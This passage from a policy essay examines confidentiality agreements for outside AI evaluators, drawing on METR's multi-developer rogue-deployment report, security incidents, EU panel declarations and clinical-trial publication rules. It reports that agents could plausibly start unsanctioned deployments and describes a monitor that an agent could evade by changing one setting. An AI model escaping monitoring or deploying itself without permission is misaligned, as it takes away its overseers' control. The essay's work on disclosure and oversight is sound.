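METR trains new staff individually, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. It also warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. A rule that only bans disclosure might not cover such bets, because a person can use a secret to bet without stating it.

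These barriers limit how many people know a secret, but they can't control how those people think about the next model. METR's description includes no rule against a researcher testing one developer's model and then a competitor's. Such a rule would be hard to keep in a small organisation, and the question has become more pressing since six METR staff received employee-like access at Anthropic. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI intends to let METR study its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, with access to checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records.

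Separate teams would reassure both companies but make METR somewhat less useful, because a researcher who has seen one company's monitoring miss something will know where to look at the next. A sensible compromise might be to limit people who see training methods, which competitors want most, to one company, and let those who study safety failures move between companies.

METR's barriers also depend on its staff storing data in the right place. In an August 2026 post about two security incidents, METR (2026) sorted company data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training processes and release dates. In early May, it had accidentally left a database open to outside queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold material only from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An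 independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had reached any non-public data.

In the other incident, the barriers worked. In March an attacker stole a key from a researcher's personal server and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, so the attacker could use only public ones. After the two incidents, METR hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

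### One report on four competitors

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how an evaluator can use several competitors' secrets at once, and its executive summary describes the terms. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

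METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its own non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

The main conclusion was that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust. Because this conclusion covers the companies as a group, METR could use secrets from all four without revealing any company's secrets to a competitor. The companies could also have facts about themselves anonymised. With only four participants, anonymity gives limited protection, since each company recognises its own facts and can try to match the rest to the other three.

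Any company could also leave the pilot silently any time before it approved the release of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and METR couldn't have told readers that it had taken part. If the company with the worst results left, the public report would look more reassuring than the evidence METR had seen. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the term on silent withdrawal.

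The same need affected METR's smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

Confidentiality didn't always require leaving out comparisons between companies. METR's own policy lets staff state that it found one developer's model better than another's at a specific kind of task. But there was a good reason for caution. A member of Anthropic's staff had arranged a separate exercise in which an embedded tester attacked the company's systems, and METR included the findings. A comparison could have made Anthropic look worse simply because someone had tested its systems more thoroughly,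 and other companies might then have refused similar tests. Without a comparison, though, readers get less help in judging which company had the weakest safeguards.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and on the agreements with the companies. A freelance chemist with two clients would probably have to work out by herself whether she could comply with both contracts.

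### Declaring past clients to a government panel

Governments need advisers who have tested frontier models, and need to know who has paid them. The EU's scientific panel advises the European AI Office and can alert it to dangerous general-purpose models. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission had sought experts in areas including red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps a novice, so the best candidates were likely to have signed NDAs.

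The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to list every job, consultancy and other professional relationship of the past five years with organisations that had an interest in the panel's field, giving the organisation's name, the dates and a description for each. Applicants had to declare on their honour that the form was true and complete, and the Commission would reject incomplete forms. It publishes the forms of the applicants it appoints but asks search engines not to show them. Neither the form nor its guidance has an exception for a client that an NDA forbids the applicant to name.

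If the chemist applies for the next panel in 2028 and the Commission uses the same form, she would have to list both developers. If she did the September work through a contractor such as Mercor, she could name the contractor, but its rules would forbid her to name the client, and she might not know who it was. A contract exception for disclosures "required by law" probably wouldn't help, because applying is voluntary. She could ask for written permission, leave the client unnamed and risk rejection, or not apply.

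Declaring a client doesn't disqualify an expert, because the guidance allows the Commission to appoint someone with a declared interest and exclude her from certain meetings or votes. Current ties are more serious. The call excluded anyone in "a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI models when they applied, and an NDA whose secrecy duties haven't expired is arguably such a relationship. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) is narrower and covers only relationships that could affect the expert's independence. A remaining duty of secrecy probably wouldn't disqualify her under that rule. But if the panel discussed a model she had tested, she might have to stay silent about what she knew, and her colleagues could reasonably want to know why.

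An exception for secret clients would hide the conflicts that the form is supposed to reveal. Private disclosure to officials would be better. In the United States, outside experts who serve temporarily on federal advisory committees usually file a confidential financial report, which the agency's ethics officials can read and the public normally can't. An expert with a strict NDA would still need permission to name a developer in the report, but the developer would have less reason to refuse. But the public would have to trust the officials to spot conflicts.

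Joining the panel can also create a new use restriction. Under the regulation, a member who wants information the Commission has obtained from a developer must first declare that she will use it only for the stated purpose. She must then also keep that information out of any later work for a competitor.

An organisation that names its partners openly can work with several developers more easily. METR lists the developers it has worked with and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. It also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The public can see that METR works with both the regulator and the companies it regulates, but not whether an agreement with a developer stops METR from using what it learned from that developer when it advises the office.

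### Whether experts have lost work

It is hard to find a documented case of an expert who declined an evaluation, or whom a developer or panel turned away, because of an earlier NDA. The closest example involves a company, Scale AI. After Google cut ties with Scale over Meta's investment in it, some of the subcontractors Scale let go may have lost work because of a secrecy concern unrelated to their own conduct, although Scale may have had other reasons for the cuts.

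The FrontierMath contributors who had doubts about OpenAI's role objected to it as the client, and no earlier agreement prevented them from contributing. OpenAI hasn't published how often subcontractors' staff ask to do overlapping work for another lab, or what it decides.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. An expert who turned down a project because of an old NDA might have to reveal a confidential client to explain why, and a developer that chose someone else because of the NDA would have no reason to tell her. Researchers could use the Commission's published declarations to check how many of the 60 panel members list past work for a developer or a contractor company, and could ask the unsuccessful applicants whether an NDA had affected their forms. People who never applied would be harder to reach, but universities could ask their chemists and biologists.

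## Drafting better terms

Drafters of these agreements must make at least nine choices about secrecy. Broad terms mostly favour the developer, and narrow ones the expert. A good contract will probably mix them, because a developer can have strong reasons to keep its training methods secret indefinitely but no comparable reason to do so for a physician's grades.

| Choice | Broad version | Narrow version |
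|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Everything the expert learns or produces | Whatever the developer marks as secret, plus a short list such as model weights and training methods, but not the expert's own findings |
| How long secrecy lasts | Indefinitely | Until a stated date for each kind of information |
| Who reviews a publication | The developer must approve the text and has no deadline | The developer may comment within a fixed number of days, and silence counts as consent |
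| Which redactions the developer can make | Anything non-public | Only passages in named categories, with a reason each time |
| Who settles disputes | The developer | A neutral reviewer whom both sides choose in advance |
| Whether the expert may disclose limits | Only with the developer's permission | She may always state what she could not see or print |
| What she may tell authorities | Only what a law or court order requires, after warning the developer | Any danger or suspected illegality, without warning the developer |
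| What she may reuse elsewhere | Nothing | Her skills, her own questions and, after a delay, any fault she found |
| Whether she may name the agreement | No | She may name the developer and publish the terms, but not her fee |

### What is confidential, and for how long

A broad definition of confidential information protects the developer when its own staff are careless, as when an engineer mentions next month's release over lunch without marking the remark as secret. But the expert can never be sure what she may repeat, and she loses control of her own professional judgement. Under a narrow definition, the developer has to label what is confidential, and anything it forgets to label may become public. That is manageable for a physician who grades answers at home, because everything reaches her in writing. An embedded assessor sees too much for labels to work, so her contract needs to list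 the categories of information that are secret. Either contract can give the developer ten days to confirm in writing that something an employee said aloud was confidential.

The definition of confidential information should also cover the expert's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that evaluators have material to protect too. If a developer trains its next model on an evaluator's test questions, the model's score on them will mean little. OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems was only verbal. Putting such a promise in writing places little burden on an honest developer, though it then has to keep the questions away from the staff who assemble training data.

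Indefinite secrecy is easy to administer because the developer never has to decide what still needs protecting, but the expert has to keep remembering which facts about long-abandoned models she may not mention. With fixed dates, the developer takes on the work and some risk of choosing too short a period. A checkpoint's score might need protection until the developer releases or abandons the model, and a training method might need it for years. For security flaws, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days after the researcher reports them.

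The contract also needs a rule about notes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that a ban on taking copies off the premises could make a developer more relaxed about what evaluators see inside. But an evaluator without notes can't defend her report if the developer later disputes it. The parties could place the notes in escrow with a neutral third party, though the developer would then have to trust one more organisation with its secrets.

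### Reviewing and redacting a report

The right to approve a draft protects the developer against any mistake in it, including mistakes nobody foresaw when writing the contract. It also lets the developer block a paper or delay it until interest in the model has faded. If the developer can only comment, and only by a deadline, it can still catch factual errors and accidental leaks, but it has to find an engineer and a lawyer to read the draft in time.

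Three weeks seems a fair time for a company to review a paper about one AI model before publication. METR gave companies a week to review the draft of its spring report on four developers. For university research with industry sponsors, US National Institutes of Health guidance from the 1990s treats a publication delay of 30 to 60 days as generally reasonable. The review period should start when the expert sends the full draft. Any second review should cover only the passages she has changed, since otherwise each correction could restart the review period.

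A developer with the right to redact anything non-public doesn't have to argue over each passage, but it can remove the evidence for every conclusion. Limiting redactions to named categories protects the evidence better, and the wording of those categories matters a lot. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, would allow redaction of security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential information, but would not let a company remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

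"Commercially sensitive" covers much more than "intellectual property". News that a model gives dangerous medical advice is commercially sensitive. White used almost the same phrase to justify all of Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report. An expert who accepts the phrase should ask the developer to define it, for example as information that would help a competitor train or run a model more cheaply.

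If the developer decides whether a passage fits a category, it can interpret the categories as broadly as it likes. A neutral reviewer, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle the question within days, while a court might take a year. The developer would have to show its secret to another outsider, and the expert would have to accept that the reviewer might rule against her. Charnock and colleagues mention the cheaper option of publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. This works well for disagreements over what the evidence means, but it can't settle whether readers may see the evidence.

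### What the expert may say about the work

A developer that controls statements about gaps in a report can stop readers from guessing what it removed. The expert then has to publish a conclusion that looks better supported than it is. If she has a right to disclose the report's limits, using it causes the developer some embarrassment but, with careful wording, reveals very little confidential information. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

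*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for such a statement, in which auditors report their level of access, the time and computing power they had, their conflicts of interest, and how others reviewed their work. An individual red-teamer could cover most of this in a paragraph. OpenAI thinks the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim a test was designed to address, and an expert can't do this properly if she isn't allowed to mention gaps in her access.

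Interviews need a separate rule, because an employee may be mistaken or may reveal something by accident. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. A company could still decline to confirm anything awkward, but readers would see that it kept declining.

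A contract that allows only legally required disclosures gives the developer time to protect its secrets before an official sees them. It also stops the expert from volunteering a warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve any whistleblowing rights an evaluator already has. This would help a red-teamer in Dublin, but a contractor in California has few such rights. Her contract should itself permit confidential reports to public authorities. Officials might misunderstand or leak what she tells them, but the developer could reduce that risk by asking to list the authorities in the contract.

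Charnock and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement for evaluation organisations, in which the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report about a particularly serious concern. The agreement would set the threshold for reporting, name the body and specify what the evaluator must still leave out. They think developers may resist this while assessments remain voluntary.

A complete ban on reuse protects the developer's investment but can leave other companies' models open to an attack the expert already knows. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports of flaws to everyone they affect. A contract could allow the expert's report to be shared this way after the first developer has had time to fix the flaw. That developer would be paying for some of its rivals' safety testing, and could reasonably want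 them to accept the same term.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest restricting evaluators' next jobs for a different reason. An evaluator who must wait before joining a developer she assessed, or its competitor, has less reason to please a future employer. US law imposes a one-year wait like this on senior bank examiners. California's ban on non-competes would usually prevent a contract from imposing one on an employee there. A waiting period would also put off recruits, because developers are among the main employers in the field.

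Keeping the agreement secret can prevent competitors from learning that a developer is testing a new model. This reason mostly expires when the model is released. But while the secrecy lasts, the expert can't declare a conflict of interest to a journal or a government panel. The agreement could let her name the developer in confidence to people who need to know about conflicts, and publicly after the release. Naming the reviewer without publishing the findings could mislead readers, though. Charnock and colleagues warn that readers may take the fact that a company had a review as evidence that its practices were adequate.

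### Whether narrower terms would reduce access

The main argument for broad terms is that access to unreleased models is mostly voluntary, so a developer that worries about what an evaluator will publish can show her less or invite nobody. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the engagement's purpose and dates. They think it could encourage developers to take part, but they also recommend that developers guarantee not to block publication. METR's spring report shows that concessions can help secure access, since four competitors opened their internal models to METR on terms that let each of them withdraw partway through.

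In the recent agreements, evaluators with stronger publication rights have tended to get more access, the opposite of what this argument alone would predict. Anthropic's October terms gave METR unusually wide access with narrow redactions, while its other evaluators got less access and broader redactions. OpenAI also gave METR more access in its November agreement than in June, and replaced approval of the whole text with a right to redact.

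These are only a few cases. Both companies already knew METR, and they made their promises after the Hugging Face attack, when they were under pressure to accept scrutiny. An unknown evaluator who demanded the same terms might get nothing. A developer's trust in the evaluator and outside pressure on the developer seem to affect access at least as much as the wording of the NDA.

Laws can also weaken the developer's threat to withhold access. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer under that requirement can't go without an auditor to avoid signing a narrow NDA. It could still choose an auditor who accepted broader terms, so a legislature that requires audits would also need to regulate what auditors may publish.

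Developers can protect some secrets without restricting what experts write. Charnock and colleagues list possible safeguards, including company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on offsite copies. Developers have reason to worry about security. In 2026, attackers tried but failed to reach METR's internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. *Ensuring mutual privacy* explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides' material during a test. These could protect model weights and test questions, but people would still have to decide whether to make the result public.

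The argument about access is weakest for annotators, who have no inside access for the developer to withdraw. If their NDAs were narrower, the contractor would have to write different terms for different projects, and the developer would lose some control over what people learn about its model's weaknesses.

### Whether outsiders can check the conclusions

Deep access is less valuable to the public if nobody else can examine the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own views. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends on difficult judgements. She thinks readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should have to trust those judgements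 as little as possible.

Published evidence also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company. It brings in scientists who have less to gain from rapid progress than developers' employees do. It also helps competitors learn from one another. Cotra writes that companies learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult.

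A contract could let evaluators publish results about safeguards by default and let the developer redact information about training. Developers can object that publishing results would help rivals move faster, and sometimes it would. But the details that help a rival make its models safer often differ from those that help it make them more capable. For example, the share of dangerous actions that a monitor missed is useful to a safety team but of little use to a training team, whereas the settings of a training run are mainly useful to a training team.

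METR's November study is a harder case because the speed of Anthropic's research was both the safety question and the commercial secret. Anthropic says it wants its evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Sharing that understanding helps METR reach a sound conclusion, but it doesn't let an outside economist check METR's reasoning. The best remaining term may be one that lets the evaluator give a confidential copy of such evidence to someone with the power to act on it, as Transluce will do for a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

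Cotra accepts that limited staff time and companies' intellectual property will always keep some material out of reports. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on methods but left out the team's prompts and code.

### Findings that could help someone cause harm

If an unreleased model gives a biologist workable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, her transcript will still be dangerous after the developer retires the model. A two-year limit on secrecy would therefore be a mistake, and her agreement should not give her the right to publish the transcript.

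Without it, she could still report that the model gave expert-level help, describe in general terms how she tested the model, and explain whether the safeguards stopped the answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations that covers what each test measures, how evaluators carry it out and how the results affect decisions. The group includes people from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI. If specialists who work on these dangers want fuller reports, a developer should need a specific reason to forbid one.

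A jailbreak is different because the developer may be able to fix it, and other developers can then learn from it. The 90 days usual in software security may be too short, since a company can't always remove a jailbreak by changing a few lines of code. The agreement should allow extensions, but the developer shouldn't be able to grant itself one, because it might be tempted to call an embarrassing result dangerous. The expert shouldn't decide alone either, since she wants to publish. A government institute with expertise in biological weapons could decide instead.

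Evaluators also keep some information secret without developers requiring it. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical, under norms that apply to its own research. A developer that objects to narrow terms on safety grounds could ask to see an evaluator's rules before insisting on a veto.

### Published proposals

Longpre and colleagues (2024) propose protections for researchers who test public models and have signed only the ordinary terms of service. Developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research under their disclosure rules, to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and not to limit research because it might be against the company's interests. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave the companies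 that discretion at the time.

OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to cover some safety research after reading an early draft, so a published proposal can change a developer's wording. The 2025 paper also proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs. These protections wouldn't release a tester from an NDA on an unreleased model, but her contract could easily include the good-faith rule.

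For embedded assessors, both the AI Evaluator Forum and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have editorial control and developers to have narrow redaction rights. The forum also asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly, and want the developer to respond publicly, explaining which recommendations it will adopt.

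The forum also has a standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, and SecureBio follows an expanded version of it in every assessment. The letter lists METR's spring report as an early example of adoption. But the companies in that report could redact any non-public information about themselves, so an evaluator who adopts AEF-1 may still accept much broader redactions than the letter recommends.

Evaluators disagree about what they should investigate. Apollo Research proposes to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. In its OpenAI pilot, for example, it will test the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are too vague to verify and wants open-ended investigations instead, closer to METR's practice. A list of claims makes an agreement easier to negotiate because the developer knows roughly what the report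 will cover. But an evaluator may find a serious problem outside those claims, so her contract should give unexpected safety findings the same publication rights as planned ones.

These proposals do little for annotators, who work under a contractor's standard terms. Practice varies even for evaluation organisations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, acknowledges that its members often differ in their aims and approaches to outside assessments. Charnock and colleagues suggest contract templates so that nobody has to draft each agreement from scratch. A template for individuals might be even more useful, since a physician earning a few hundred dollars from a project is unlikely to pay a lawyer.

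### The ban on gag clauses in health-record software

American hospitals once signed contracts that could keep clinicians from discussing faults in health-record software. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts involving six of the largest vendors, and all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

Congress banned such restrictions in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and the detailed federal rule took effect in June 2020. The rule protected communication about six subjects, including security, usability and users' experiences. Vendors could not enforce existing clauses that violated it, and had to remove them when they next renewed or changed the contract. They had a strong reason to comply, because the ban was a condition of certification and hospitals can lose Medicare payments if they don't use certified software.

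The effect on patient safety is less clear. Federal officials do not appear to have published any measure of whether clinicians discuss faults more often, or to have withdrawn a vendor's certification over a gag clause.

A similar ban for AI would need a different penalty, because developers don't need a federal certificate to sell a chatbot. It would also need to cover different people, because the 2020 rule mainly protected the software's users and still let vendors restrict their own employees and contractors. If copied word for word, the rule would protect a physician who uses a chatbot in her clinic but not one the developer pays to grade it.

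The rule let a vendor keep outside testers quiet about what they learned solely from testing an unreleased product, but once the product was on the market, the vendor generally had to let them discuss the protected subjects. A red-teamer could ask for the same term today, but she would also need a date after which she may discuss checkpoints that the developer never releases.

### Publication clauses in clinical trials

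Clinical-trial contracts resemble AI testing agreements more closely, because a company pays outside experts to test its product before the public can buy it. In a 2006 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty protocols restricted the investigators' right to publish. Half of the 44 gave the sponsor ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles published from these trials mentioned the restrictions.

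Editors of leading medical journals announced in 2001 that they would not publish trials whose sponsors controlled the decision to publish. In a 2005 survey of administrators at 107 American medical schools by Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, more than 85 per cent said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. But 41 per cent would let a sponsor forbid investigators to share data with outsiders after the trial. The schools thus protected the right to publish conclusions better than the right to share the evidence. AI evaluators whose contracts allow broad redaction have a similar problem.

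A 2007 US federal law required sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of finishing, and to disclose there whether an agreement restricted what the lead investigator could say. The register distinguishes agreements that let the sponsor delay the investigator's disclosures for up to 60 days from those that allow delays of up to 180. AI developers could publish the same information about their agreements with evaluators without revealing secrets about their models.

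Disclosure rules still need enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in The Lancet in 2020 that, of 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due, 41 per cent had reported them within the one-year deadline and 64 per cent had reported them, on time or late. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined any sponsor for reporting late.

Medical schools have contract offices and can refuse a trial, whereas a freelance red-teamer usually negotiates alone. A 60-day publication delay also matters more for a model, which its developer may replace within months, than for a drug, which stays the same. Drug regulators normally see detailed trial data before they approve a drug, even if the journal article is incomplete. But no public authority routinely receives the full evidence about a frontier model, so a passage that a developer cuts from an evaluator's report may never reach anyone outside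 the company who could act on it.

### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a developer offers an expert this term, which is invented but similar in breadth to some real ones:

> Everything the Expert learns or produces during the Services is Confidential Information. The Expert shall not publish or disclose it without the Company's prior written approval.

The developer can refuse for any reason or simply not answer. A narrower version could read:

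> The Expert may publish her findings, including findings about unreleased models. She will send the Company the full text 21 days before publication. Within that time the Company may point out errors of fact and require her to remove specific passages that would reveal: (a) model weights, source code, training methods or unannounced release dates; (b) practical instructions for causing serious harm; (c) personal data or a third party's confidential information; or (d) a working method of bypassing a safeguard or security control, until the Company fixes the fault or 90 days pass after the Expert reports it, whichever comes first. The Company will name the category and give a reason for each removal. It may not remove a passage because it is unfavourable. If the Company does not reply within 21 days, the Expert may publish, except for material in category (b). If the parties disagree, the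 Reviewer named in this agreement will decide within 10 days at the Company's expense, and the Expert may publish the undisputed text meanwhile. She may state that the Company removed material and explain how this affects her conclusions. This clause does not limit confidential reports to public authorities, and it prevails over any other confidentiality term.

The final words prevent the conflict the virologist faced, when one clause seemed to permit a publication that another forbade. Information in category (b) stays confidential indefinitely, even if the developer doesn't respond, because the instructions remain dangerous. If a jailbreak would give practical help with a biological weapon, the developer could put it in category (b) instead of category (d), and the expert could ask the reviewer to check that choice.

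A fault described in METR's spring report shows how this would work. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One of them covered only activity that Anthropic's software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Charnock and colleagues recount that an agent could relabel its activity by changing a single setting and avoid the monitoring entirely.

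Suppose an independent expert finds the same fault at another developer, reports it on 1 March 2027 and submits her full draft that day. Under the original term, she would have to wait for approval that might never come. Under the new one, she could publish on 22 March that agents could escape monitoring by changing one setting, and she could include her general method and how serious she thought the fault was. The developer could make her leave out the name of the setting until it fixed the fault or until 30 May, whichever came first. Anthropic fixed another fault from METR's exercise in less than 24 hours, so this developer might also fix its fault before she published and have no reason to remove anything.

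The developer might argue that the whole finding would help competitors by showing them how its monitoring works. That isn't one of the listed reasons, so the reviewer should reject the argument unless the expert's draft reproduced source code. Competitors could use her paper to check their own monitoring for the same weakness. The developer would have to accept some embarrassment and perhaps awkward questions from customers. If it removed the name of the setting, she could tell readers that she had left out one technical detail and that this didn't change her conclusion.
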